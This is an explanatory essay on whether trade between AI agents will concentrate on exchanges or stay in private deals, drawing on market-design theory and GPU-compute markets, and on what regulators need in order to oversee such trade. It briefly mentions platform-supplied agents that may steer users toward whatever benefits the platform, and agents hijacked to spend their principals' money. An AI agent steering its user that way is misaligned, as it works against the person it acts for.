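# Will trade between AI agents centralize on exchanges, and what would that mean for oversight?

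## What agents trade, and the ways a market can be organised

AI agents are programs built on AI models that act on someone's behalf, for example by searching, negotiating, ordering and paying. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. In 2025 and 2026 agents began to buy and sell in real markets, and economists have started to ask how those markets will work once many deals have agents as both buyer and seller. Trade might concentrate in a few central venues or stay spread across many private deals. The outcome matters to regulators, who need somewhere to look to see what agents are doing with other people's money, and someone to instruct if they want to stop an agent.

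In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, including shoppers and businesses whose agents answer customers. They also sort agents by who supplies them. A "bring-your-own" agent carries its user's instructions from site to site. A "bowling-shoe" agent is supplied by the platform where the deal takes place, as a bowling alley lends shoes, and it may steer the user toward whatever benefits the platform.

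In the simpler form of agent commerce, only the buyer has an agent, which visits an ordinary web shop and clicks through pages made for people. Mastercard's head of product called the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" for this business (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*). But an agent in a shop can ask only what the shop's forms allow. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caterer whose website offers a basic contact form, so a person has to follow up on any unusual request. If the caterer has an agent too, the two programs can exchange questions, conditions and offers directly. The shop's layout and listed prices then no longer fix the form of the deal, so somebody has to decide how agents meet and how they arrive at a price.

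In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a small classified-ads market for employees in its San Francisco office for one week in December 2025. Its Claude models interviewed each participant about what they might sell or want, then wrote the listings and did all the haggling. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. The employees handed over the goods themselves, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

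Some things that agents buy are nearly uniform, unlike second-hand snowboards, which are all different. Computing time is one example. AI firms already rent time by the hour on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, in several kinds of market.

### Prices, gains and liquidity

Suppose four agents each want to buy 1,000 GPU-hours and four others each have 1,000 to sell. The most each buyer would pay per hour (its willingness to pay) is $3.00, $2.60, $2.20 and $1.80. The least each seller could accept per hour without losing money (its cost) is $1.20, $1.60, $2.00 and $2.60.

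Cost in this sense depends on the seller's alternatives. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out that computing capacity is perishable, because nobody can store an unused hour and sell it tomorrow. Renting out a chip therefore costs its owner little if it would otherwise sit idle, but if another customer is waiting for it, the cost is whatever that customer would have paid.

The gain from a trade is the most the buyer would pay minus the seller's cost. When the buyer who would pay the most trades with the seller whose cost is lowest, the gain is $1.80 an hour. The next pair gains $1.00 and the third $0.20. The last pair doesn't trade, because the buyer would pay at most $1.80 and the seller needs $2.60. The three trades, of 1,000 hours each, gain $3,000 in total, which is the most these eight traders can gain.

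At any price between $2.00 and $2.20, exactly three of the buyers want to buy and exactly three of the sellers want to sell. Such a price is market-clearing because the quantity on offer equals the quantity in demand. A double auction finds this price from the bids and asks that traders submit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the auction as sorting bids from the highest down and asks from the lowest up, then setting the price where the two lines cross. The submitted bids and asks may differ from what traders would really accept. At $2.10, the buyer willing to pay the most and the seller with the lowest cost each gain 90 cents an hour, while the third buyer and seller gain only 10 cents each. Traders with a high willingness to pay or a low cost are "eager" traders, and they have the most at stake in how a market works.

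A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell quickly at close to the going price. GPU rental had very little liquidity in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year contracts for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March, up from $1.70 the previous October, and found short-notice capacity of every type sold out. Being able to resell matters as much as being able to buy, because a firm that can resell its spare hours risks less by reserving them. SF Compute, which runs an exchange for GPU time, says its customers recover 25% of their spending on average by reselling unused hours.

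### One purchase, made three ways

An agent buying 1,000 GPU-hours could use an exchange, a venue where many buyers and sellers submit orders and one common rule matches them and sets prices. SF Compute sells time on nodes of eight GPUs, so the order would be for 125 node-hours, such as five nodes for 25 hours. The agent has to turn its principal's goal into an order that states the type of machine, the number of nodes, the delivery window and the highest acceptable price. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) argues that such markets would not be possible without this translation, because a buyer might prefer one chip but accept more hours on an older one, and an agent can express those trade-offs as a structured bid.

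The exchange's matching engine finds the seller, and the buyer never learns who it is. The price comes from the order book, the list of open bids and asks. In the sample quotes that illustrate SF Compute's *Orderbook* documentation, sellers offer two nodes at $17.42 per node-hour and five more at $17.43. Our agent would take both nodes at the lower price and three at the higher, and pay $2,178.25, or about $2.18 per GPU-hour. Its order also moves the market, because the next buyer finds the cheapest offer a cent dearer than before. That movement is price impact. It is tiny here and would be large if the next offer stood at $25. (An order book that matches continuously produces a run of slightly different prices, whereas an auction that collects orders and clears them together produces one.)

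When an agent places a buy order, the exchange SF Compute holds enough of the agent's credits to cover the most the order could cost, which at a limit of $17.50 would be $2,187.50. It also reserves the seller's machine time so that nobody can sell the same hours twice. After the match, it releases the unspent $9.25 and takes a fee from the seller. It records each execution and publishes orders and executions without the traders' identities.

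On a platform, one firm controls who can join and how listings are displayed, while sellers set their own prices. Vast.ai runs such a marketplace, where owners rent out GPUs. An agent uses the platform's search tools to find listings and then chooses one itself. Owners can set any hourly rate, according to the firm's *GPU Hosting Earnings Calculator*, though the customer's price may also include a charge for running the marketplace. The firm collects from the customer and credits the owner by the second. It also holds the full record of who rented what. Platforms often add services that an order book lacks, and Rothschild and colleagues mention trusted suggestions, insurance and dispute resolution.

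In bilateral bargaining, one buyer and one seller settle the terms between themselves. Buyers of computing time have long done this by telephone. In Salmon's description of the business in 2025, an executive at an AI company calls a cloud provider and asks for a price. An agent can bargain with many sellers at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start negotiating earlier, run more negotiations in parallel and hold out longer than people do, because agents are limited by computing power rather than by people's time.

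The price can then land anywhere between the seller's cost and the most the buyer is willing to pay. If the $3.00 buyer from the earlier example meets the $1.20 seller, both gain whether the price is $1.30 or $2.90, and neither knows what similar buyers paid that morning. Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* quotes Carmen Li, chief executive of the data firm Silicon Data, as saying that companies pay "wildly different prices" for the same GPU capacity because they lack a benchmark. Li has an interest in saying so, since Silicon Data sells price indices, but the complaint fits a market where each trader sees only its own quotes. The two parties also agree between themselves how payment is made. A buyer that pays in advance risks never receiving the machines, while a seller that lets the buyer pay afterwards risks not being paid. Each side keeps its own record of the deal,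 and nobody else has one unless they report it.

### Five functions, each central or dispersed

The three purchases differ in who performs five functions. Admission and identity means deciding who may trade and establishing who they are. Matching pairs a buyer with a seller. Price formation sets what the buyer pays. Payment and clearing moves the money and handles the risk that one side defaults. Many financial exchanges leave that risk to a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. SF Compute gets similar protection by holding both sides' stakes in advance. Record-keeping preserves what happened in a form that someone can check later.

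A market can centralize any of these without the others, as plans for GPU futures show. A future is a contract that fixes a price today for a later date. In May 2026 CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator, and Silicon Data announced futures tied to indices of GPU rental prices. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one chip's time, and settles in cash, so no machine changes hands. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes this plan and a rival one from Nodal Exchange, and points out that both need a common unit of computing time. CME had hoped to open trading in early October but would not have approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission by then, according to The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. At the end of October the exchanges were still preparing, and the regulator had received more than 100 responses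 to its request for comment, as Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

If these contracts do open, a firm could use a public exchange to protect itself against a price rise, then negotiate privately for the machines it needs. The reference price would be set centrally, but the delivery of computing time would be as dispersed as before. The table compares this case with three others.

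| Arrangement | Admission and identity | Matching | Price formation | Payment and clearing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange that holds funds and capacity | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Platform with sellers' own prices | Central | Shared: platform displays, buyer chooses | Dispersed | Central | Central |
| Private deal that follows a public price index | Dispersed | Dispersed | Largely central | Dispersed | Dispersed |
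| Private deal paid through a card network | Partly central | Dispersed | Dispersed | Central | Central for the payment, dispersed for the terms |

The claim that agent trade "will centralize" could mean any of these, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. Even if one payment network handled every agent's purchases, agents could still face different prices. Technical standards for agents are developing along the same divisions. Aldridge notes that separate protocols now let an agent reach a service, pay for it and identify itself, but none of them allocates a scarce resource when many agents want it.

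### What overseers need to do

Oversight of this trade consists of four tasks, which the purchase of 1,000 GPU-hours can illustrate. An overseer may be a public regulator, the operator of a venue or a principal checking on its own agent.

An overseer has to see that compute hours were sold, when, and at what price. On SF Compute, anyone with access to the order book can see this. When two companies trade privately, the same information is in their own logs.

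Overseeing a purchase by an agent requires tracing it from the account to the agent and then to the principal who gave the instructions. A public order book without names does not help with this. The operator knows which account paid, but the account does not by itself identify a person. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one party can run many fake identities (a Sybil attack) and that a user banned from a platform can open new accounts.

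Overseers have to be able to stop a harmful deal, for instance when a thief has taken over an agent and is spending its principal's money. How long they have to do so depends on what the agent is buying. If it is renting machines for 25 hours, an operator could refuse the order, freeze the credits or shut off the machines partway through. A seller could not take back a data file once the agent had downloaded it.

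Finally, the overseer has to limit the damage when many agents fail together. For example, a hundred purchasing agents might read the same false report of a chip shortage and all bid for the same machines within a minute. Each order might look reasonable by itself, so checking transactions one by one would miss the problem. Aldridge explains that agents make such failures more likely because those running on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, whereas markets cope well with traders who make independent mistakes. The overseer needs to see many agents at once and be able to slow them all down, for example with a trading halt or a cap on orders.

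### Three forecasts

Forecasts for agent trade differ over which market functions will be centralized. One is that trade will move to exchanges through unravelling, in which the most eager traders leave private bargaining first and each departure makes bargaining worse for those who remain. Another is that agents will keep bargaining in pairs or spread their trade across many competing venues. The third is that platforms and payment networks will control who may trade and how money moves, while sellers keep setting their own prices.

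## The case that trade will move to exchanges

The economic argument for exchanges predates AI agents. *Markets versus Negotiations* (Neeman and Vulkan, 2010) shows that, under fairly general assumptions, when buyers and sellers of the same good can choose between an exchange and bargaining in pairs, they abandon bargaining until all trade takes place on the exchange.

### An example with six traders

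Their example has three buyers, named here for the most they would pay for one unit of a good (Buyers 10, 9 and 2), and three sellers, named for their costs (Sellers 0, 1 and 8). On an exchange, any price from 2 to 8 clears the market. At a price of 5, Buyers 10 and 9 trade with Sellers 0 and 1, while Buyer 2 and Seller 8 don't trade.

Now suppose the six traders bargain in pairs instead. Each buyer meets a seller at random, and the two split their gain equally. Buyer 10 pays 5 to Seller 0 and gains 5, pays 5.50 to Seller 1 and gains 4.50, or pays 9 to Seller 8 and gains 1. These outcomes are equally likely, so its average gain is 3.50, compared with 5 on the exchange.

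| | Exchange, price 5 | Bargaining, random pairing | Bargaining, efficient pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 10 and Seller 0, each | 5 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Buyer 9 and Seller 1, each | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Buyer 2 and Seller 8, each | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All six together | 18 | 14 | 18 |

The four eager traders prefer the exchange, and would even if nobody else came, because a price of 5 also clears a market that contains only them. Once those four have moved there, Buyer 2 and Seller 8 have only each other to trade with, and no price is acceptable to both.

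Random pairing wastes 4 of the possible 18 because it sometimes matches an eager trader with someone who has little to offer. AI agents might be much better at finding the right partner. The last column of the table shows Neeman and Vulkan's answer to whether good matchmaking would keep traders in the bargaining market. In this case, Buyers 10 and 9 meet only Sellers 0 and 1, with both combinations equally likely, and nothing is wasted. Buyer 10 still averages only 4.75, because half the time it deals with Seller 1 and bears part of that seller's higher cost. Buyer 10 and Seller 0 both do better on the exchange.

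Buyer 9 and Seller 1 would rather bargain, but only while the most eager pair stays. If that pair leaves, the best these two can do is trade with each other for 4 each, which is what the exchange would give them anyway. (Neeman and Vulkan write that they would be better off following. In the example as it stands they would be no worse off, and any risk of meeting Buyer 2 or Seller 8 would tip the balance.)

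Unravelling can also take several steps, as the GPU traders from the previous section show. At an exchange price of $2.10, the $2.20 buyer would gain 10 cents an hour. It averages 22.5 cents from bargaining, with random pairing and an equal split, because it sometimes meets a seller with a very low cost, so it stays at first. The $3.00 buyer leaves because it averages 57.5 cents from bargaining and would gain 90 cents on the exchange. The $2.60 buyer and the two cheapest sellers would also gain more on the exchange, so they leave too. The $2.20 buyer is then equally likely to meet the $2.00 seller and gain 10 cents, or to meet the $2.60 seller and gain nothing. Its average falls to 5 cents, so it would now do better on the exchange, provided that the $2.00 seller moves with it.

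### The general argument

In the general model, new buyers and sellers arrive in every period, and each wants to trade one unit of the same good. Each trader knows only its own value or cost, which lies between 0 and 1, and may not know how many other traders there are. A trader can go to the exchange, bargain, or wait for the next period, but waiting is risky because the trader may drop out of the market before trading. Neeman and Vulkan make assumptions about the prices that each way of trading produces, rather than modeling each step of the bargaining, so their result covers many kinds of bargaining.

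For the exchange, they assume that buyers' and sellers' price expectations converge as more traders join, which they call convergence of beliefs. A buyer with a value of 1 expects a slightly higher price than a seller with a cost of 0 does, because the buyer knows the market has at least one very eager buyer, and the seller knows it has at least one very eager seller. This difference shrinks as the market grows because any one order has less effect on the price.

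It follows that eager traders on a large exchange keep nearly all the gain they create. Write v for a buyer's value and c for a seller's cost. A seller who asks for exactly c expects to gain at least the expected price minus c, since it doesn't have to sell when the price is lower. In the same way, a buyer who bids v expects to gain at least v minus the expected price. Adding the two gains cancels the price, apart from the small difference in expectations:

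buyer's gain + seller's gain ≥ v − c − ε (on the exchange)

Here ε shrinks towards zero as the exchange grows. The buyer and the seller need not trade with each other for this to hold.

There are three assumptions about bargaining:

- The price lies between c and v, because trade is voluntary.
- A trader who can meet a given partner can't avoid sometimes meeting a slightly less eager one.
- The price rises with v and with c, strictly so for at least one of them. An eager buyer therefore pays more, or an eager seller accepts less, or both.

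Take the most eager buyer and the most eager seller who are still bargaining. The buyer gets its best price from that seller, because all the other sellers have higher costs and charge at least as much. The seller likewise gets its best price from that buyer. But both sometimes have to deal with others, so on average they gain less than they would from each other:

buyer's gain + seller's gain ≤ v − c − Δ (in bargaining)

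The unravelling result follows from combining the two inequalities, where Δ is greater than zero. Let v* be the value above which every buyer prefers the exchange, and c* the cost below which every seller does. Suppose v* is higher than c*. A buyer at v* and a seller at c* could then trade profitably, and by the definition of these thresholds each likes bargaining at least as well as the exchange. But once the exchange is large enough that ε is at most half of Δ, the two together gain more there than in bargaining, so at least one of them must prefer the exchange, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out equal thresholds, so v* must be lower than c*. The buyers who still bargain then have values of at most v*, and the sellers have costs of at least c*, so no buyer and seller among them can trade profitably.

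Neeman and Vulkan show that the bargaining inequality holds beyond haggling, both in a market of dealers who each quote their own prices and in one where every seller holds a separate auction. Eager buyers pay more on average in both, so an exchange with a single price should draw trade away from these markets too.

### How an exchange gets started

The proof applies only if the exchange already has many traders. If everyone else is bargaining, a trader who goes to the exchange finds nobody to trade with. Bargaining by everyone is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by switching alone. To decide which outcome is more plausible, Neeman and Vulkan ask whether groups of traders could gain by switching together.

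They use two standard definitions. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group can change its members' choices in a way that benefits at least one of them and harms none. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand group moves that are themselves stable, meaning that no smaller part of the group would gain by breaking away again.

Trading on the exchange is a strong Nash equilibrium. Any group that left to bargain would contain a most eager buyer and a most eager seller, and by the two inequalities at least one of them would lose. Universal bargaining isn't even coalition-proof. A group of buyers with values of 1 and sellers with costs of 0 could move to the exchange together and get, on average, the price they would have bargained with each other, without having to deal with anyone less eager.

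This group could be a small share of the whole market, which makes bargaining look fragile, but the construction is somewhat artificial. In a market that contains only these extreme traders, the price is 1 when buyers outnumber sellers and 0 when sellers outnumber buyers. Neeman and Vulkan let the numbers vary at random so that the price is right on average, which satisfies the traders only because the model assumes they don't mind risk. The traders also have to be able to communicate and coordinate. In practice, anyone who opens an exchange for AI agents has to solve this coordination problem by getting eager buyers and eager sellers to turn up at the same time.

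### What private information costs

In the six-trader example, two traders who meet both know the size of the gain they are splitting. Real bargainers usually have to guess it, which gives the exchange a further advantage. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) describes a seller who would accept $48 and a buyer who would pay $52. If both knew this, they could settle on $50. But a buyer who thinks the seller might accept as little as $25 may hold out for less than $50, while a seller who thinks the buyer might pay $75 may hold out for more. Both are behaving sensibly, but they can still miss a deal that would have gained them $4 between them.

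In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining procedure completes every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, unless an outsider puts in money or one side takes part against its own interest. The proof assumes that the value and the cost are independent, that each can fall anywhere within some range, and that the two ranges overlap. It covers every set of bargaining rules because a mediator could get the same results by asking both sides for their true values and then carrying out the strategies they would have used themselves. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which neither side gains by lying.

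The theorem assumes that both sides already bargain as well as possible, so replacing people with more skilful agents would not remove the loss as long as each agent keeps its principal's value private.

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best procedure then completes a trade only when v exceeds c by at least ¼. In one simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same moment and trade halfway between the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium the seller asks for ⅔c + ¼ and the buyer offers ⅔v + 1/12, so they trade when v is at least c + ¼. Gresik and Satterthwaite put the loss at 15.6% of the possible gains. For every worthwhile trade to be completed, an outsider would have to pay the pair an average subsidy of 1/6, which is as much as the pair would gain on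 average from trading.

If buyers' values and sellers' costs for an hour of GPU time were spread evenly between $1 and $3, a buyer's value would have to exceed a seller's cost by at least 50 cents for them to trade. A buyer who values the hour at $2.20 would never trade with a seller whose cost is $2.00.

The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however the deal turns out. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that when this assumption fails, two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. This exception may apply to someone selling a house, but it seems less relevant to a company's agent that buys computing time every day.

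On an exchange, the loss from private information shrinks quickly as traders join. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a double auction that sets the highest price at which the market clears. Sellers have no reason to misstate their costs, because a seller's ask never determines the price it receives. Buyers bid below their true values to lower the price, but by less as the market grows. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a buyer bids two-thirds of its value when there are two buyers and two sellers, and 92% when there are twelve of each.

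| Number of buyers (and of sellers) | Gains lost in the double auction | Gains lost at a price fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.75% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.18% | 12.6% |

The last column is for a venue that sets one price in advance and holds a lottery when too many traders want to buy or sell. It also gathers all the traders in one place, but it makes little use of what they know. A buyer who would gain a lot is as likely to miss out as one who would gain almost nothing. The double auction does better because it ranks traders by their bids and asks.

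Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams proved in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (1994) that the pattern is general. With m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which traders misreport shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the lost gains from trade shrink at least as fast as 1/m². Doubling the number of traders roughly halves the misreporting and cuts the loss to about a quarter. The loss falls faster because the trades that misreporting prevents are increasingly ones that would have gained little. Satterthwaite and Williams found in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* that, in the worst case, no other mechanism reduces the loss at a faster rate if traders must join willingly and the mechanism must pay for itself on average.

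These models mostly assume that traders' values are independent. Values for computing time probably aren't, because one popular new AI product can make many firms want chips at once. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) allows for correlated values and finds the same rates of improvement. In its calculations, the loss could be negligible with as few as 8 or 16 traders on each side.

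Rustichini and colleagues also derived the convergence of beliefs that Neeman and Vulkan assume, so the exchange side of the unravelling argument is well supported. Based on these figures, an exchange for a standard good could work well with a dozen active buyers and a dozen sellers. But each trader in these models wants only one unit. An AI company that wants a tenth of all the chips on offer could still move the price substantially, however many small traders were present.

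### An experiment with human traders

Kugler, Neeman and Vulkan (2006), in *Markets versus Negotiations: An Experimental Investigation*, tested the theory by having a bargaining market and a centralized market compete. Buyers with a high willingness to pay and sellers with low costs kept preferring the centralized market, until "few opportunities" for worthwhile trade remained outside it. The wording in the 2003 discussion paper of the same title was "almost no opportunities". Both results are close to the theorem's prediction that no such opportunities remain.

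The experiment supports the most distinctive part of the theory, the order in which traders leave. It is weaker evidence for a forecast about real markets, because the experimenters supplied a working centralized market and traders didn't have to start one.

### How AI agents change the argument

Neeman and Vulkan did not write about AI agents, so applying their model to agents is analysis rather than evidence. How well the model fits depends largely on whether an agent can hide its principal's eagerness from the other side.

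A seller's agent might infer how eager a buyer is from its past purchases, its deadlines or news that it has just raised money. If a buyer willing to pay $3.00 and a seller willing to accept $1.20 split the gain equally, the price is $2.10. If the seller's agent knows the buyer's limit and can take 90% of the gain, the price is $2.82. On a large exchange, the same information helps the seller very little, because everyone pays the same price. Buyers therefore have a stronger reason to leave bargaining for an exchange when sellers know more about them.

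Sellers who are better at inference would rather keep bargaining, and an exchange needs both buyers and sellers. Suppose sellers take 90% of every gain in the six-trader example, with random pairing. Seller 0 then averages 6.3 from bargaining and would not move to an exchange with a price of 5. But 7 is also a market-clearing price, and at 7, Seller 0, Seller 1 and both eager buyers all gain more than they do from bargaining. So the exchange can still attract these traders when sellers are better at inference, but it has to open at a price that favours sellers.

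Agents that conceal eagerness weaken the assumption that eager buyers pay more when they bargain. If agents on both sides could get the same price whatever their principals' values, eager traders would have no reason to leave bargaining for an exchange. Keeping data private isn't enough. In the game where both sides name a price, neither knows the other's value, yet each extra dollar the buyer is willing to pay still raises the price by 33 cents, because an eager buyer offers more to avoid losing the deal. To get the same price however eager its principal is, an agent would have to bargain as if its principal weren't eager and accept losing some good deals.

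An agent can risk losing a deal if many others are available. Neeman and Vulkan discuss earlier work on "frictionless" bargaining, which can lead everyone to trade at the market-clearing price without an exchange. This requires a very large number of anonymous, infinitely patient traders and no uncertainty about overall supply and demand. Agents that negotiate with hundreds of sellers at once and never get tired would come closer to these conditions than people do. Agents trading computing time would still fall short, because demand is hard to predict and an unused hour is worth nothing the next day. But if bargaining between agents came within a cent of the exchange price, a modest exchange fee would keep traders away.

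Agents could also make it easier to start an exchange. Thousands of human buyers would struggle to switch to a new exchange on the same day, but a company that supplies agents to all of them could redirect their orders with one software update. However, a company that profits from steering its users' agents would have little reason to send them to a new exchange.

### A proposed exchange for agents' services

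*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a venue where agents would compete to do work for people. The idea comes from online advertising, where an exchange auctions the space on a web page within 100 milliseconds, while the page is loading. In one example, a user needs a business trip to Beijing for no more than $3,000. Software on the user's side turns such a request into a structured task with a goal, budget, deadline and quality requirements. The exchange sends the task to "hubs", which coordinate teams of agents, and each hub bids with its own travel plan. The exchange compares the bids on price, quality, time and risk, chooses a winner and manages the payment. The payment would depend on the second-best score, a rule meant to encourage truthful bidding.

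When too few hubs qualify, the exchange drops the auction and assigns the task directly, at a standard price based on past data. This is sensible, since auctions work badly with few bidders. But a new exchange would have few bidders and no past data to base the price on.

Yang and colleagues tested ways of allocating tasks to agents in 1,350 simulated trials, using agent profiles based on ten real software tools. Their auction reached an average quality score of 0.934, compared with 0.929 for picking agents at random and 0.938 or 0.939 for three other simple rules. These differences are small relative to the standard deviation of about 0.06. The simulation also assumed that agents report their abilities honestly and know all about the tasks and each other. Private information is one of the main reasons to expect an exchange to beat bargaining, so a test without it can't show that an exchange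 would do better. Yang and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept.

The design also differs from the exchange in Neeman and Vulkan's model because each task has its own auction, so two users who want the same trip at the same moment could pay different prices. Neeman and Vulkan count separate auctions by sellers as decentralized trade, and these would be separate auctions by buyers. Hubs would also see the user's budget, which is a direct clue to how eager the user is. Agent Exchange would centralize admission, matching, payment and records, but most prices would still be set in separate auctions.

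### Limits of the argument

Neeman and Vulkan offer several reasons why people still negotiate over goods that an exchange could handle. One is that the goods may not be identical. If quality varies, a buyer may prefer a supplier it knows and expects to deal with again, an idea that theories of trading relationships develop. But Neeman and Vulkan note that even in Kranton's 1996 model of such relationships, all trade eventually moves to the centralized market if that market is large enough at the start. Because varying quality limits the forecast, it fits AI agents trading an hour on a standard GPU node much better than agents trading the second-hand snowboard in Anthropic's experiment.

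Joining an exchange can also be costly. The result should still hold if bargaining costs about as much, but an exchange may require things that private deals don't, such as money deposited in advance. An agent with little spare cash might choose a private seller that offers credit, even at a higher price.

Someone also has to run the exchange, and will usually want to be paid. Neeman and Vulkan compare their model with that of Rust and Hall (2003), in which traders can deal immediately with a central market maker or wait one period to deal with a middleman. The market maker charges a wider spread (the gap between its buying and selling prices). Eager traders pay it to avoid the wait, while less eager ones go to the middlemen. Even when trading costs almost nothing, the market maker keeps a positive spread to make a profit, so some trade always stays outside the central market.

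Myerson and Satterthwaite found a similar problem with a broker who controls all trade between one buyer and one seller. With values between 0 and 1 as before, the broker earns the most by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. This rule loses half of the possible gains from trade, compared with about 16% under the best bargaining procedure. The owner of a venue that agents couldn't avoid would have the same incentive to restrict trade. If agents could leave, some would go back to bargaining when fees were high.

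Finally, because exchange prices go up and down, two cautious traders might prefer to agree privately on the average price. Neeman and Vulkan reply that a centralized futures market could protect them from price swings and would draw traders away from private agreements in the same way. The planned GPU futures would be a market of this kind.

If costs like these stop the unravelling partway, Neeman and Vulkan still expect the traders with the most to gain to use the exchange and the rest to keep bargaining.

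## The case that trade will stay bilateral or split across venues

Many financial assets do not trade on a single exchange, even when they are uniform. Most bonds, currencies and loans trade over the counter (OTC), where customers trade with one dealer at a time. Shares trade on many exchanges at once. Malamud and Rostek (2017) report in *Decentralized Exchange* that the New York Stock Exchange handles less than a quarter of the trading in the stocks it lists. The rest goes to more than 10 public exchanges, more than 30 private ones and over 200 networks run by brokers and dealers.

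Bargaining in pairs and fragmentation (the division of trade in one good among several venues) are different outcomes, and an argument for one may not support the other. The 1,000 GPU-hours from earlier and a custom research task help to distinguish them. In the research task, a manufacturer's agent buys a report on which of the manufacturer's suppliers are likely to fail in the next year. Nobody else wants that exact report, and the manufacturer may need a year to find out whether it was any good.

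### Groups that gain by leaving an exchange

Peivandi and Vohra (2021), in *Instability of Centralized Markets*, argue that any centralized market will fragment "except in special circumstances". Their model leaves out the usual explanations, such as regulation or differences in how urgently traders want to deal, and everyone in it wants one unit of the same good at the same moment. The market in the model fragments because traders keep private what the good is worth to them and are few enough to affect the price.

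For example, suppose a venue lets one buyer and one seller trade a GPU-hour at a fixed price of $2.40. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between $1 and $3. Someone then invites both to desert the venue for a side venue where the buyer pays $2.00, the seller receives $1.98 and the organizer keeps 2 cents. If either declines, both go back to the old venue.

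Any buyer who values the hour at more than $2.00 accepts the invitation. A seller with a cost of $1.20 would gain $1.20 at the old venue if the buyer will pay $2.40, but only 60% of those buyers will. The seller can therefore expect to gain 72 cents there, compared with a certain 78 cents at the side venue. Sellers with costs up to $1.35 accept for the same reason.

If the old venue had fixed its price at exactly $2.00, no such offer would have drawn traders away. In this example, the most eager buyer and the most eager seller would each choose $2.00 if they could dictate terms. When their choices differ, any fixed price between the two can keep traders from leaving, as long as the seller's choice is higher and values follow a fairly regular pattern. But whoever sets the price has to know how traders' values are distributed.

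The general theorem, in Peivandi and Vohra's 2017 draft, covers any number of traders. It applies to venues that need no subsidy, give traders no reason to lie, and have rules that don't depend on a forecast of traders' values. Every such venue has some distribution of values under which a group of traders would leave. Suppose instead that no group would leave under any distribution, and take any buyers and sellers who ought to trade with each other. If the venue ever gave them less in total than they could gain among themselves, they would leave in a market where those values were very likely. The venue would therefore have to complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, which is impossible when values are private. The theorem is weaker than "inevitable" suggests, because it doesn't show that a group would leave under every distribution.

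Most double auctions fall outside the theorem because traders gain by misstating their values, and whether a side venue can draw traders away from them depends on the details. Some traders would leave the procedure from the previous section, where one buyer and one seller each name a price and trade halfway between. If values again range from $1 to $3, those who leave are buyers with values of about $2.06 to $2.31 and sellers with costs of about $1.69 to $1.94. These pairs usually can't trade under the halfway procedure, because the buyer's value must exceed the seller's cost by at least 50 cents. A side venue could charge the buyer $2.06, pay the seller $1.94 and complete 7 trades in 12, chosen at random. More eager traders would stay where they were, since they would lose more from a 5-in-12 chance of not trading. But no simple offer of fixed prices can draw a single buyer and seller away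 from the auction that Satterthwaite and Williams studied, if traders bid as the two economists expect.

The same coordination between AI agents that would help an exchange open would also make it easy for a group to leave. In Peivandi and Vohra's model, a side venue can be as simple as one trader making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a few chosen others, and that trader needs no better information than the others have. An agent could send thirty counterparties an offer that lapses unless all of them accept.

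### Why two theorems seem to disagree

Neeman and Vulkan proved a seemingly opposite result, that once everyone trades on the exchange, no group can gain by leaving to bargain. The results differ partly because Neeman and Vulkan assume that traders who leave can only bargain, which gives them worse prices the more eager they are to trade, whereas Peivandi and Vohra let them design their own rules, including a single price for everyone who joins.

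The size of the exchange matters at least as much. Neeman and Vulkan assume one so large that no trader affects the price and eager traders keep all the gain they create. No side venue can offer them more, whatever its rules, and one that charges a fee offers less. Peivandi and Vohra make a similar point about their own theorem. As the number of traders grows and the price approaches the market-clearing one, the profit from running a side venue shrinks to zero. Freedom to design the rules therefore helps a side venue only when the market is small enough for traders to move prices.

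A market for standard computing time might centralize or split. With a dozen traders on each side, the double auctions described earlier waste so little that a side venue would probably have little to offer. If three or four AI companies did most of the buying, leaving the main exchange would look much more attractive. But they would leave for another venue with its own price, so the theorem supports fragmentation and has little bearing on haggling. It has even less bearing on the research report, because it assumes identical units.

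*Coexistence of Centralized and Decentralized Markets* (Idem, 2021) finds a stable split between a marketplace and private bargaining. In its model, traders either join a for-profit marketplace or search for a partner at random and bargain. Those with very high or very low values use the marketplace, and those in the middle search for themselves. This outcome is unique under the added condition that no pair of traders would leave it together.

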